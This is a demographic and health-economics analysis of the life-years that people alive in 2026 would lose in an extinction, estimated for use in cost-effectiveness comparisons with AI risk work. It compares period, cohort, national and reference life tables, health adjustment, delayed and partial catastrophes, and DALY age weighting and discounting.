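The total of 372 billion life-years comes from the UN's world period table for 2026. Other tables give from about 360 to 460 billion for the same 8.3 billion people, and a deduction for ill health brings the total below 300 billion. The tables are based on different assumptions about the life each person would otherwise have had, which could be a life at today's death rates, a life in a healthier future, a typical life in the person's own country, or the longest life that present conditions allow anywhere.

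### Period and cohort tables

A period table applies today's death rates to everyone's future. A cohort table follows people born in one year and uses the death rates projected for each year of their lives. Sanderson and Scherbov (2007), in *A new perspective on population aging*, treat cohort life expectancy as the proper measure of the years a person can expect to live. They add that period tables are much more widely available but can give quite different results from cohort tables when lifespans are increasing.

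Cohort tables are scarce because demographers can complete one from recorded deaths only after nearly everyone in the cohort has died. When Sanderson and Scherbov compared period and cohort tables on historical data, they had to stop at 1945 for Sweden and 1941 for England and Wales. Any cohort table for people alive today is partly a forecast.

A simple forecast shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the risk of dying at every age falls by 1 percent a year from 2026 onwards. By the time today's 10-year-old is 80, the risk at that age will have halved. Today's 60-year-old will be 80 in only 20 years, when the risk will be about 18 percent lower than now. The child therefore benefits from much more of the improvement:

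| Age in 2026 | Years left, period table | Years left, death rates falling 1% a year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 1.5 |

Repeating this calculation for every age band raises the world average from 44.8 to about 49 years and the total to about 408 billion life-years. Children under 15 are 24 percent of the population but account for about 41 percent of the extra years.

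A 1 percent annual fall in death rates is a cautious assumption by recent standards. It would raise life expectancy at birth by about 1.4 years in the first decade, half the average pace since 2000. A fall of 2 percent a year would roughly match the average pace and bring the total to about 455 billion life-years. But today's 10-year-olds would then live another 84 years on average, which requires rapid progress to continue for most of a century. At half a percent a year, the total would be about 388 billion.

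Death rates do not always fall. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) reports that death rates in high-income North America rose by 32 percent among people aged 25–29 between 2011 and 2023, and by 50 percent among people in their thirties. In Eastern Europe, the rate rose by 54 percent among people aged 15–19. These increases have a limited effect on life expectancy because few people die at these ages, but they show that steady improvement at every age is an assumption.

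A period table avoids forecasting, but it holds one year's death rates constant, even if that year was unusually bad. According to GeoRank, world life expectancy at birth fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and was back to 73.2 by 2023. Applying the 2021 table to today's population would assume pandemic death rates for the rest of everyone's life and lower the total remaining life-years by roughly 20 billion.

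The cohort table is in principle the better choice for estimating how much life people now alive would lose. The period total is best read as a low estimate, correct only if medicine and living conditions stop improving. It is still a useful starting point, since anyone can reproduce it from published tables, while the cohort total of 408 billion life-years depends on an assumed rate of progress.

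### World and national tables

The world table gives every newborn 73.8 years, while national tables give a newborn 85.1 years in Japan and 55.0 in Nigeria. The gap is smaller among adults because it no longer includes deaths in childhood, but a 30-year-old still has 55.6 years left in Japan and 37.2 in Nigeria, compared with 48.0 on the world table.

These differences do not quite cancel out over the whole world. Weighting each country's life expectancy at age 30 by its population gives an average age at death of 76.9, about 1.1 years below the world table's 78.0. Using national tables, and allowing for the different age structures of rich and poor countries, would lower the world total by roughly 10 billion life-years, to about 362 billion, or 43.6 years per person.

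National tables give a lower total than the world table because young and old people tend to live in different places. A child's remaining years depend mainly on death rates in later life, and the world table takes those rates from the countries where most old people live now. Africa has relatively few old people, but it has about 30 percent of the world's people under 19 and a half, compared with 19 percent of the world's total population. The world table therefore gives many African children lower death rates in old age than their own countries have today.

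That does not make the national figure more realistic, because a national period table holds death rates constant. African life expectancy at birth rose by 10.9 years between 2000 and 2026, from 53.9 to 64.8, while Europe's rose by 5.5. If African death rates keep falling faster than the world's, today's African children may well live longer than their national tables imply, which would offset some or all of the 10 billion.

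WHO (2024) has produced national life tables every year for all its member states since 1999, but the underlying death records are much less complete. The GBD 2023 collaborators report that in 2015–19 official registers captured 99.6 percent of deaths in high-income countries but only 6.5 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. With better data and a new statistical model, they raised their estimates of death rates at ages 5–14 in that region by an average of 87 percent compared with the previous edition, and lowered those for people aged 50 and over by 13 percent.

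These revisions have opposite effects on a child's remaining years, and the smaller percentage revision can have the larger effect because far more people die after 50 than between 5 and 14. The revised estimate of world life expectancy at birth in 2023 is 73.8 years, 0.6 more than the UN's. The uncertainty about African mortality is therefore a reason to give little weight to a 10 billion life-year difference between the world and national totals.

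### The reference life table

Global health researchers often use an ideal life table instead of a national or world one. The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which estimates the harm from diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories, uses a reference life table with much longer life expectancies. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which coordinates the study, describes its method in *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table*. For each age, IHME finds the lowest death rate observed in any place that had more than 5 million people in 2016, for either sex and in any year studied, and then combines those rates into a single table.

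The ideal table describes an imaginary population with the best survival record at every age. Its life expectancy at birth is about 89 years, compared with 88.2 for women in Japan in the UN's 2026 figures. It gives a 20-year-old about 69 more years and an 80-year-old about 13, whereas the world table gives them 57.3 and 8.5. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) uses the same ideal table to compare countries' pandemic losses.

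The standard life expectancy at birth has risen over successive versions from an early 80 years for men and 82.5 for women. According to *Quantifying years of life lost in Australia*, the 2010 edition used 86.02 years for both sexes, and Australia's official burden of disease study still relied on that edition after the 2019 table appeared. For estimates based on the 2010 and 2013 GBD studies, WHO used a higher standard of 91.9 years. This was the highest national life expectancy then projected for 2050, and no country had yet reached it.

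On the 2019 GBD table, the people alive in 2026 have about 459 billion life-years left, an average of 55.3 each. That total is 23 percent higher than on the world period table. The proportional increase is largest among older people, at about 50 percent for those aged 65 and over, compared with 18 percent for children under 15. A WHO-style standard that added another three years at most ages would bring the total to roughly 480 billion.

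### Should every death be measured against the same ideal?

The main argument for a reference table is that deaths at the same age should count equally wherever they happen. Under national tables, a newborn's death in Japan counts for 55 percent more than a newborn's death in Nigeria. Nigerians have shorter lives largely because of poverty and preventable disease, so under a national table their deaths count for less because they were already disadvantaged. Oddly, if conditions in a country got worse, each death there would also count as a smaller loss.

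Researchers who compare countries therefore tend to prefer a common standard. *The Burden of Disease due to COVID-19 (BoCO-19)*, a protocol for a study of southern and eastern Europe and central Asia, uses the GBD table for this reason. Its method assigns some remaining years to everyone who dies, even at 100 or older.

A study for a single government may need a different life table. *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* uses Dutch life tables because they better represent what Dutch health policy could gain. It describes the GBD standard as aspirational, a level that all countries might be able to achieve. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that global burden estimates use standard tables, while studies of a particular country often use local ones.

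The obvious objection to using the reference table for extinction is that most people would not have lived those extra years. If a catastrophe is prevented, a Nigerian child still lives with Nigeria's hospitals, roads and infectious diseases, not with the lowest death rates ever recorded. If this objection is right, the 459 billion life-years include 87 billion that people would have lost anyway to ordinary causes of death.

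Defenders of the reference table can reply that it measures how far people fall short of a possible life. A child who dies of malaria has missed that life, even if another disease would probably have killed the child at 50. This is a good reason to use the table when ranking causes of death, since it judges every cause by the same standard. It is a less convincing reason to use it for extinction, where we want to know how much life the catastrophe itself would take away.

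A better reply is that death rates will fall, so people will live longer than the period table suggests. If they fall by 1 percent a year, the total rises by 36 billion life-years, which closes about two-fifths of the gap between the period and reference totals. At 2 percent a year, the gap almost disappears, but the years are distributed differently by age. A 10-year-old then has 84 years left and a 60-year-old about 25, whereas the reference table gives them about 79 and 30. The reference table therefore gives older people too many years to serve as a forecast.

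The equality argument also doesn't require such a long standard life. The world table already gives a 10-year-old in Nigeria and a 10-year-old in Japan the same 66.8 years, and its total is realistic, close to what national tables produce. The remaining reason to use the reference table is that many published DALY figures use it, so an estimate for AI risk must use it too to be comparable with them.

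The choice of table also changes how deaths at different ages compare. The death of a 20-year-old counts for 5.3 times as many years as the death of an 80-year-old on the reference table, and 6.7 times as many on the world table. The 5.3 comes from the remaining years listed in the table for each age. Madden stresses that it is not an ethical weight and does not make one age group more worthy than another.

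### Adjusting the lost years for health

None of the totals so far deducts anything for illness. DALY accounts count lost years in full because they record illness separately, in the people living with it, whereas QALY accounts reduce those years for expected illness. Turner and colleagues say that analysts usually take the length of life in a QALY estimate from local survival data. This lowers the estimate further, because it normally starts from a shorter life than a DALY estimate based on the reference table.

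We can estimate the reduction from WHO's figures for healthy life expectancy, which deduct time in poor health according to its severity. Healthy life expectancy is 11.7 years below total life expectancy at birth and 7.7 years below it at 60. If we assume that the deduction falls steadily between those ages and stays at the same share of remaining life after 60, a 10-year-old's 66.8 remaining years become about 56 healthy ones. The total for the whole population then falls from 372 billion years to about 296 billion.

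This is a reduction of about a fifth, which may be slightly too large because WHO and the UN use different life tables. If the true deduction were two years smaller at most ages, the reduction would be about a sixth. WHO's severity weights also differ from QALY scores. Turner and colleagues explain that DALY weights come from global surveys and apply everywhere, while QALY scores usually reflect a local population's preferences.

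Health adjustment raises a fairness problem much like the one with national tables. In a QALY count, the death of a person with a lasting disability counts as a smaller loss than the death of a healthy person of the same age. When everyone dies, this does not favour one victim over another, because no one is choosing whom to save. It does matter when a donor compares preventing extinction with a programme for people in poor health, whose lives would count for less than the average life saved by the AI work.

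### World totals and fair comparisons

The table below gives the result of each choice for the 2026 population. The numbers are original estimates or rounded values, except for the individual figures on the world period table.

| Life table | Years left at 10 | Years left at 60 | World average | World total (billions) | Change from world period table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World period table | 66.8 | 21.7 | 44.8 | 372 | – |
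| National period tables | varies | varies | 43.6 | 362 | −3% |
| World table, death rates falling 1% a year | 73.9 | 23.2 | 49.1 | 408 | +10% |
| GBD 2019 reference table | 79 | 30 | 55.3 | 459 | +23% |
| World period table, adjusted for health | 56 | 14 | 35.7 | 296 | −20% |

The same extinction can therefore amount to 296 billion QALYs or 459 billion DALYs, a figure 55 percent larger.

Both sides of a comparison must use the same life table and treat health in the same way. Suppose a donor compares one newborn saved from malaria with one average life saved by AI work. On the world period table, the newborn's life counts for 1.65 times as many years. With death rates falling by 1 percent a year, the ratio is 1.67, and on the reference table it is 1.61. But if the malaria estimate uses the reference table and the AI estimate uses the world period table, the ratio rises to 2.0, which makes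 the malaria programme look about a fifth better than it should.

If the newborn is Nigerian and both sides of the comparison use national tables, the ratio falls to 1.26, because the child has 55.0 years left and the average person in the world has 43.6. This is consistent, but it values the malaria programme less because people die young in the country where it works. A donor who objects to that should use the world table or the reference table for both options.

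## Catastrophes that come later or kill only some people

The total of 372 billion life-years assumes that the catastrophe happens in 2026 and kills everyone. Estimates of extinction risk often cover several decades or a century, and some catastrophes would leave most people alive. Changing either assumption changes both how many people die and how many years each of them loses.

### People alive today, 10 and 30 years from now

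By 2036, people alive today will have lived some of their remaining years, so a catastrophe then can't take those years from them. The life-years still at stake equal today's total minus the years they live before the catastrophe.

Based on the world period life table, about 680 million of the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026 will die over the next ten years. The group will therefore live about 80 billion life-years in that time, compared with 83 billion if everyone survived. That leaves 292 billion life-years at stake in 2036, 21 percent fewer than in 2026.

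To calculate this by age, we multiply the number of people in each band by their chance of surviving ten years, then by life expectancy at the age they will have reached. Someone aged 62.5 has an 82 percent chance of reaching 72.5, when they would have 12.9 years left. They can therefore expect an average of 10.6 years of life after 2036, compared with 19.8 years from today. The life-years at stake per person fall by almost half for this age group, but by only 14 percent for children aged 5 to 9.

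The table gives original calculations from the UN's 2026 figures, with death rates held constant. The last column also includes people born after 2026.

| Year of catastrophe | People alive today who are still living (billions) | Their average years left | Their life-years (billions) | Life-years of everyone alive then (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.30 | 44.8 | 372 | 372 |
| 2036 | 7.62 | 38.3 | 292 | 384 |
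| 2046 | 6.79 | 32.4 | 220 | 390 |
| 2056 | 5.81 | 27.0 | 157 | 393 |

Average years left falls by only 6.5 in the first decade, because most of those who die had few years left anyway.

For short delays, subtracting one year per person for each year of delay is accurate enough, and gives 289 billion life-years for 2036. For 2056 the same method gives 123 billion, which is more than a fifth too low, because it subtracts the full 30 years even for the 2.5 billion people who will have died before then.

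If death rates fall by 1 percent a year, the total starts at 408 billion and drops to about 328 billion in 2036 and 190 billion in 2056.

### Counting whoever is alive at the time

The last column of the table assumes that births continue at the pace that produced today's 642 million children under 5. On that assumption, the total for everyone alive rises slightly, and by 2056 it is 2.5 times the life-years that people alive today will have left at that point. With 10 percent fewer births, the 2056 total would be about 369 billion life-years, still more than twice as large.

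Lewis describes person-affecting views that support each way of counting. On one view, only people who exist now matter, so preventing a later catastrophe is worth less. Another view also counts people who will exist whatever we do. Lewis's example is a bomb with a 1,000-year timer, which harms the people it kills even though none of them is alive when someone plants it. This view counts everyone who dies in a later extinction, but not the descendants they would have had.

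A commenter objected that small disturbances change when people conceive, and therefore which children are born. A large safety project would change the identity of almost everyone born after it began. If so, the present population includes almost everyone who will exist regardless of what we do, and the second view counts few people beyond those the first counts. Lewis agreed that the problem is hard, but thought that people with person-affecting sympathies would rather try to solve it than accept that a destructive act stops being wrong if its effects come late enough.

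Counting only people who exist now also makes a donor's priorities change over time. In 2026, such a donor values preventing a catastrophe in 2036 at 292 billion life-years. In 2036, the donor values it at 384 billion, because the nearly 1.3 billion children born since 2026 count by then. The donor may then regret having spent too little on preparation.

Lewis expected population ageing to reduce the life-years at stake in later catastrophes, while a commenter thought longer lives would largely make up for it. In the table, the average years left per person falls from 44.8 to 40.9 by 2056, but total life-years still rise because the population grows. Falling death rates would raise the later totals further.

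Another commenter had helped build a model that assigned 25 QALYs to each death in a projected 2050 population of 9.8 billion. Its total of 245 billion QALYs almost matched Lewis's 247 billion life-years, but Lewis counted the people alive in 2018 and did not adjust for health. The 25 QALYs also look low, since people in 2050 would have an average of about 41 years left at current death rates, or roughly 33 after deducting a fifth for ill health.

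### The dispute over Lewis's century of risk

Lewis assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over a century, spread evenly at 1 in 10,000 per year, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would cut the risk by one-hundredth. Lewis compared one year's spending with one year's reduction in risk.

One commenter thought that this undercounted the benefit 100-fold. The commenter treated the century as a single block and compared a cost of 1 billion with a fall in the century's risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, which made the project look about 100 times as cost-effective. Lewis replied that the 1 billion would have to be spent every year. The commenter, who had assumed a one-off payment, withdrew the objection.

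A second commenter also took the $1 billion as a single payment, but worried that this made the estimate too favourable. Lewis explained that a single payment that lowered the risk for the whole century would be a much better bargain than the one in the model, 100 times as good if later people counted as much as those alive today and less if they did not.

In the age-band calculation, if a catastrophe is equally likely in every year of the next century, people alive today would have an average of about 106 billion life-years left when it came, or 29 percent of the present total. A payment that cut the risk equally in all 100 years would therefore be worth about 29 times as much to them as one that made the same cut in the first year alone. The first commenter's method applied today's total to the whole century, which overcounts the benefit to people alive today by a factor of 3.5.

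The overcount is smaller over shorter periods. In another comment on the post, the writer assumed a 1-in-10 risk that AI would kill everyone within 50 years and multiplied it by 8 billion lives. If that risk is spread evenly over the 50 years, the catastrophe would take, on average, 53 percent of the life-years that people alive today have left now.

### Combining a yearly risk with the shrinking total

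For a risk that continues over many years, we multiply the chance of a catastrophe in each year by the life-years at stake in that year, then add up the results:

expected loss = Σ(*S*ₜ × *h*ₜ × *L*ₜ)

Here *S*ₜ is the chance that no catastrophe has happened before year *t*, *h*ₜ is the chance of one in that year if none has happened before, and *L*ₜ is the number of life-years that people alive today still have left.

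Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year for 30 years. The first year contributes about 3.7 billion life-years to the expected loss. The thirtieth contributes 1.2 billion, because people alive today have fewer years left by then and there is a 25 percent chance that a catastrophe has already happened. The expected loss over all 30 years is about 69 billion life-years.

Multiplying the overall 26 percent chance of catastrophe by 372 billion life-years gives 97 billion, which is about 40 percent too high. If we count whoever is alive when the catastrophe happens, the expected loss is about 100 billion life-years.

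A continuing risk also reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe this year, because the people saved might die in a later one. With a 1 percent risk every year for the rest of their lives, people alive today have about 285 billion expected life-years left, compared with 372 billion without that risk. A donor who can lower the risk in only one year should use the smaller number.

### When the death toll depends on age

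If a catastrophe kills 10 percent of people regardless of age, it causes 830 million deaths and the loss of 37 billion life-years, a tenth of the world total. We can use the world average of 44.8 years per death only because age makes no difference to who dies.

COVID-19 mostly killed older people. *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries* (Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and colleagues, 2021) reports about 1.28 million deaths and 20.5 million years of life lost, an average of 16 years per death. At that rate, 830 million deaths would mean losing about 13 billion life-years, little more than a third of the age-neutral loss.

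The average age at death was 72.9, an age at which people have about 12.7 years left on the 2026 world table. The figure of 16 years is higher partly because the study used national life tables and partly because young victims lose many years. People under 55 accounted for 30 percent of the years lost.

Official records missed many COVID-19 deaths. The researchers compared total deaths in 19 countries with the number expected in normal times, and concluded that official counts might understate the years lost by a factor of three on average. Undercounting affects the total years lost much more than the years lost per death, which would change only if the uncounted victims were older or younger than the recorded ones. Many victims were already ill, so they probably had fewer years left than other people their age.

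Goldstein and Lee (2020), in *Demographic perspectives on the mortality of COVID-19 and other epidemics*, found an even larger age effect in the United States. Americans had 45.8 years left to live on average, while those who died of COVID-19 had 11.7. A million COVID-19 deaths would have removed 0.3 percent of the population but only 0.08 percent of its remaining life-years. They cite an estimate that victims had about one year less to live than others of the same age, which would make their estimate of the life-years lost about 8 percent too high.

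COVID-19 death rates rose by about 11 percent with each year of age, close to the 10 percent for deaths from all causes. Its effect was therefore similar to raising ordinary death rates for a short time. For a stationary population, Goldstein and Lee show that this reduces total remaining life by

share of remaining life lost = Δ × *H* / *A*

where Δ is the proportional rise in death rates over one year, *A* is average years left, and *H* is the average number of years lost per ordinary death divided by life expectancy at birth. With a one-third rise in death rates, an *H* of 0.15 and 40 years left on average, the loss is 1/800 of all remaining life-years.

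The 1918 influenza had a very different age pattern. According to *1918 Influenza*, nearly half of those who died were aged 20 to 40, and people under 65 accounted for more than 99 percent of excess deaths. *Age-Specific Mortality During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Gagnon, Miller and colleagues, 2013) found a peak in mortality at age 28 in Canadian and American records, which it attributes to exposure to influenza early in life.

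Goldstein and Lee put the American toll in 1918 at 675,000 deaths, with an average age of 30 and about 38.8 years lost per death. That is 26 million life-years, more than twice the loss from a million COVID-19 deaths. On today's world life table, a 30-year-old has 48.0 years left, so 830 million deaths with the 1918 age pattern would remove roughly 40 billion life-years. This is about 7 percent more than the age-neutral loss, because the average person alive today is 34, four years older than the average victim in 1918.

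Other influenza outbreaks fall between these patterns or close to one of them. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* (Viboud, Miller and colleagues, 2010) gives an average age at death of 37 for the 2009 pandemic, 62 for the 1968 pandemic and 76 for seasonal influenza. Its estimates for 2009 imply about 45 years of life lost per American death, almost the same as the average years of life remaining for people alive worldwide today.

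A catastrophe that killed 10 percent of people at every age would take away 4.5 years of life per person, far more than even the 1918 pandemic did. Rousson and Locatelli (2022), in *On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality*, divided the years lost in several European countries by each country's whole population. In 1918, the loss was 135 days per man in Spain and 247 in Finland. In 2020, the largest loss was 8.7 days, for men in Lithuania.

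### Near-total death tolls

The victims' ages matter less as the death toll approaches 100 percent, because fewer people survive. The table compares a catastrophe that kills the same share of every age group with two extreme cases, one that kills only the oldest people and one that kills only the youngest.

| Share of people killed | Only the oldest die (billions of life-years) | Deaths unrelated to age | Only the youngest die |
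|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 37 | 61 |
| 50% | 118 | 186 | 254 |
| 90% | 311 | 335 | 362 |

When 10 percent of people die, the highest possible loss is about six times the lowest. When 90 percent die, both extremes are within about 8 percent of the age-neutral result, so the world average works well for a near-extinction even if we know nothing about the victims' ages.

Counting partial catastrophes may still add a lot to the value of work to prevent extinction. One commenter on Lewis's post argued that such work usually reduces the risk of smaller catastrophes too, and thought that including them might multiply its value by ten. If each smaller catastrophe killed 10 percent of people regardless of age, the work would have to prevent 90 of them for each extinction it prevented to be worth ten times as much, or about 250 if the deaths followed the COVID-19 age pattern.

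### Engineered pandemics and the collapse of food and power

Any age pattern for an engineered pandemic is conjecture. *Back to the Future* reports that influenza pandemics shift deaths towards younger people to varying degrees, but these are natural outbreaks of a familiar disease. If earlier infections explain the peak at age 28 in 1918, a pathogen unlike any in circulation might not produce a similar peak. It might kill mainly frail people, as COVID-19 did, or it might be deadly enough to kill healthy adults at nearly the same rate, which would give someone trying to kill everyone a reason to choose it.

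The effects of losing food and power supplies are also conjecture. Hunger and dirty water would probably kill many small children, while the loss of hospitals, heating and medicines would kill many old people. If half the victims were under 5 and half were 65 or over, the average loss would be about 43 years per death, close to the world average even though no one aged 5 to 64 would have died.

Survivors might also live shorter lives, which a count of immediate deaths would not include. If a collapse killed 10 percent of people regardless of age and shortened everyone else's life by five years, the survivors would together lose about 37 billion life-years, as many as the people who died.

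## Giving different weight to years at different ages

Health economists have adjusted the plain count of life-years in two ways, both sometimes called age-weighting. Age-weighting in the strict sense values each year according to the age at which someone lives it, so a year at 25 might count as 1.5 years and a year at 80 as 0.5. The other method adjusts the whole loss from a death according to the person's age at death, for instance by counting only half the years a two-year-old loses.

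One of these methods can raise the weight of a death that another lowers. The original DALY's age weights make a two-year-old's death count for more than it would in an unweighted count of years. Years lived in early childhood get very little weight, but the child also loses all the heavily weighted years of early adulthood. A reduction for early deaths makes the same death count for less.

### The original DALY weights

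Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, set out the assumptions behind the first DALYs, including an age weight meant to reflect how much the young and the old depend on adults. *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* (2006), a handbook edited by Lopez, Mathers, Ezzati and others, gives the formula:

weight of a year at age *x* = 0.1658 × *x* × exp(−0.04*x*)

Here exp(−0.04*x*) means 2.718 to the power of −0.04*x*. The weight is zero at birth, peaks at 1.52 at age 25 and then falls slowly, reaching 0.71 at age 70. It is above 1 between the ages of about 8 and 54.

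To find the loss from a death, we add up the weights of all the years between the age at death, *a*, and the age that the person would otherwise have reached, *b*. Integrating the weight between those ages gives

weighted years lost = 103.6 × [(1 + 0.04*a*) exp(−0.04*a*) − (1 + 0.04*b*) exp(−0.04*b*)]

where 103.6 is 0.1658 divided by 0.04². A 25-year-old has 52.6 years left on the world life table, so *b* is 77.6. The two terms in the brackets come to 0.736 and 0.184, and multiplying the difference by 103.6 gives 57.2 weighted years.

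The table gives figures calculated for this report from the world period life table, for four ages and for everyone alive in 2026. The last two columns include the 3 percent yearly discount that the original DALY used.

| Age at death | Plain years | Age-weighted | Discounted at 3% | Age-weighted and discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.0 | 83.3 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| 25 | 52.6 | 57.2 | 26.5 | 32.2 |
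| 50 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| 70 | 14.5 | 8.5 | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| **World average** | **44.8** | **46.5** | **23.1** | **25.3** |
| **World total (billions)** | **372** | **386** | **191** | **210** |

Without discounting, the age weights increase the loss from deaths before about age 34 and reduce the loss from later deaths. Children under 15 account for 41 percent of the weighted years, compared with 37 percent of the unweighted years. The share for people aged 65 and over falls from nearly 3 percent to 1.6 percent. When everyone dies, these shifts largely cancel out, and the total rises by only 4 percent.

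Even that small rise comes mostly from the formula's simplifying assumption that each person would have died at exactly the age the life table predicts. Some would have died earlier and others later, and the years lost by dying earlier have more weight than the years gained by dying later. If we multiply each year's weight by the chance of living to that year, the total is about 373 billion weighted years, or 44.9 per person, almost the same as in the plain count.

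### Why the total barely moves

The change is small partly because of how the researchers set the scale. According to *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors*, they chose the constant 0.1658 so that age weights would not change the world's total disease burden in 1990. The people who lost years to disease in 1990 had a different mix of ages from the people alive in 2026, but the two groups are similar enough for the scale to apply to both.

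Another scale would have been just as reasonable. If a year at 25 counted for 1 instead of 1.52, and every other weight shrank in proportion, the total would be 253 billion instead of 386 billion, but a two-year-old's death would still count for 1.5 times as much as a 25-year-old's. The weighted total therefore has no meaning by itself, and a donor can use it only to compare options valued with the same weights.

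The handbook's chapter on newborn deaths, *Incorporating Deaths Near the Time of Birth* (2006), uses a different constant, 0.16243, which lowers every weighted figure by 2 percent. Changing the shape of the curve has little more effect. Replacing 0.04 with 0.03 moves the peak from age 25 to age 33. Adjusting the scale to keep the same total weight up to age 100 then gives a world average of about 48.

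### Discounting future years

The 3 percent discount has a much larger effect than the age weights. It makes a year of life count for less the further it lies in the future, so a year 23 years after the death has about half its full value. Including the discount in the formula for weighted years lost means replacing 0.04 with 0.07 and 103.6 with 33.8, then multiplying the result by exp(0.03*a*).

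Discounting alone reduces the world average from 44.8 years to 23.1, while discounting and age weighting together reduce it to 25.3. Children lose the most from discounting because most of their remaining years are far in the future. A two-year-old has 41 percent more unadjusted years left than a 25-year-old, but only 7 percent more after both adjustments.

*Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making* (Fox-Rushby, 2002) lists the reasons the DALY's developers gave for discounting: people prefer benefits sooner, they run a small risk of dying each year, and each additional year of life may add less than the one before. The risk of dying is a poor reason here, since the life table already accounts for it. The book also reports the criticism that the 3 percent rate is arbitrary and has little evidence to support it.

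Christopher Murray and Arnab Acharya defended discounting in 1997 by considering disease eradication, which benefits every later generation. If future health counts in full, those benefits have no limit, and society should spend its whole health budget on research and eradication and nothing on treating people who are ill now. Discounting avoids this conclusion without assuming that a future person's health matters less.

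That argument has little force in a near-termist estimate. The benefits to people already alive can't grow without limit, because they end when the last of those people dies, about a century from now. A donor who counts only living people needs another reason to discount, such as believing that a person's distant years matter less to that person today.

The discount in the table starts at death. A donor who discounts back to the date of the decision would reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe in 2036 by a further 26 percent.

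### Is a year at 25 worth more than a year at 70?

One argument for giving more weight to years lived between 20 and 40 is that people of those ages are more likely to be looking after small children or elderly relatives, so their illness or death does more harm to others. Fox-Rushby adds that the weights reflect higher productivity at those ages, as measured by wages.

This reasoning suits ordinary deaths much better than extinction. When a 30-year-old mother dies of cancer, her children survive her, and a count of her lost years leaves out the harm to them. Age weights are a rough way to include it. If everyone dies, the children die too, and the total already includes the years they would have lived. Giving their mother's years extra weight because they needed her would count part of that loss twice.

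The other argument comes from surveys. *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* reports that a number of studies found a broad preference for valuing a year of a young adult's life above a year of a small child's or an older person's. This preference could still apply to extinction if people hold it because they think a year at 25 is better for the person living it. But the size of the difference varies between studies, and some do not support giving less weight to the youngest and oldest ages.

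Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the implications of both age-weighting and discounting unacceptable. On their view, a year of healthy life has the same value whoever lives it. They also argued that measuring ill health requires different information from deciding how to spend money. A person's usefulness to others might be relevant to a spending decision, but it is irrelevant to how much health that person has lost.

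Murray and Acharya replied that age weights do not favour one group of people over another, because everyone can expect to pass through every age. A low weight based on race or sex, by contrast, would stay with a person for life. Two people who both live to 80 receive the same age weights over their lifetimes, even if one is now 25 and the other 70.

The reply works for people choosing a rule at the start of their lives, but it is less convincing to an 80-year-old who needs treatment today. That person has already lived the highly weighted years, and a health service can't go back and improve them. Age weights would roughly halve the value of their remaining years, from 8.5 to 4.1. In low- and middle-income countries, according to the handbook, age weights reduced the share of the disease burden borne by people aged 60 and over from 21 to 13 percent.

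Barendregt, Bonneux and van der Maas (1996) raised a separate objection, which is that with discounting in place, age weights increase the loss from every death between birth and age 39. This is awkward for anyone whose reason for supporting the weights is that a baby's death seems less bad than a young adult's. Murray and Lopez (1996), in *The incremental effect of age-weighting on YLLs, YLDs, and DALYs*, answered that once we have chosen the values, we should accept their consequences. That is a fair answer if the values concern years of life, but someone whose intuition concerns deaths has reason to use a different method.

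Critics also noticed that the original DALY valued a newborn's life about the same as a 20-year-old's, although some survey data suggested a fourfold difference. On the world life table, with age weighting and discounting, a newborn's death comes to 32.6 years and a 20-year-old's to 34.7. *Incorporating Deaths Near the Time of Birth* shows that the ratio between the two values rises only to 1.7 with full age weights and a 10 percent discount rate, a rate the chapter calls implausibly high.

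### The return to unweighted years

The 2010 edition of the GBD study dropped age-weighting and discounting, and later editions have not brought them back. In *The Construction of the DALY*, Anand and Reddy (2019) think this was a response to Anand and Hanson's criticism. The study's leaders had also come to present the DALY as a description of how much health people lose, after earlier emphasising the value choices built into it. There is less reason to include weights that express social priorities in a purely descriptive measure.

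Because of this change, comparisons of AI risk with older health estimates can easily mix adjusted and unadjusted figures. WHO's DALYs for 2001 both discounted future years and weighted years by age. The Disease Control Priorities Project, which compared health programmes in poorer countries, discounted future years but gave every age the same weight. Current GBD figures have neither adjustment. On the world table, a one-year-old's death counts for 1.3 times the average death in an extinction with both adjustments, and 1.7 times with neither. But if we compare the child's adjusted figure of about 34 years with the unadjusted extinction average of 44.8 years, the child's death appears to be the smaller loss.

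### The time-relative interest account

The philosopher Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account explains why a 20-year-old's death might be worse than a newborn's, although the newborn loses more years. *Severity and death* states it as a product:

badness of death = *w* × *r*

where *w* is the well-being that the person loses and *r* is the strength of the ties that would have connected the person now with the same person later. *The badness of death and priorities in health* describes these ties as psychological, and includes memories, beliefs, intentions and expectations among them. A 20-year-old has plans for the coming decades and will remember being 20. A newborn has no plans and will remember nothing of its first weeks.

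On this account, death therefore gets worse with age through early childhood, although the number of years lost falls for most of that time. *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability* explains that, on this view, dying at five is worse than dying in infancy, which is worse than dying before birth.

*Incorporating Deaths Near the Time of Birth* applies a similar idea by multiplying the loss from each early death by a number that starts at zero 13 weeks before birth and rises gradually to 1. The chapter calls this the acquisition of life potential. Its ethical reasons are that a life gains value as it becomes aware of itself and gains more as it forms bonds with others. *Life years at stake* argues that McMahan's account is the most plausible ethical basis for this multiplier. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, also values deaths differently by age.

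### One schedule applied to the world's children

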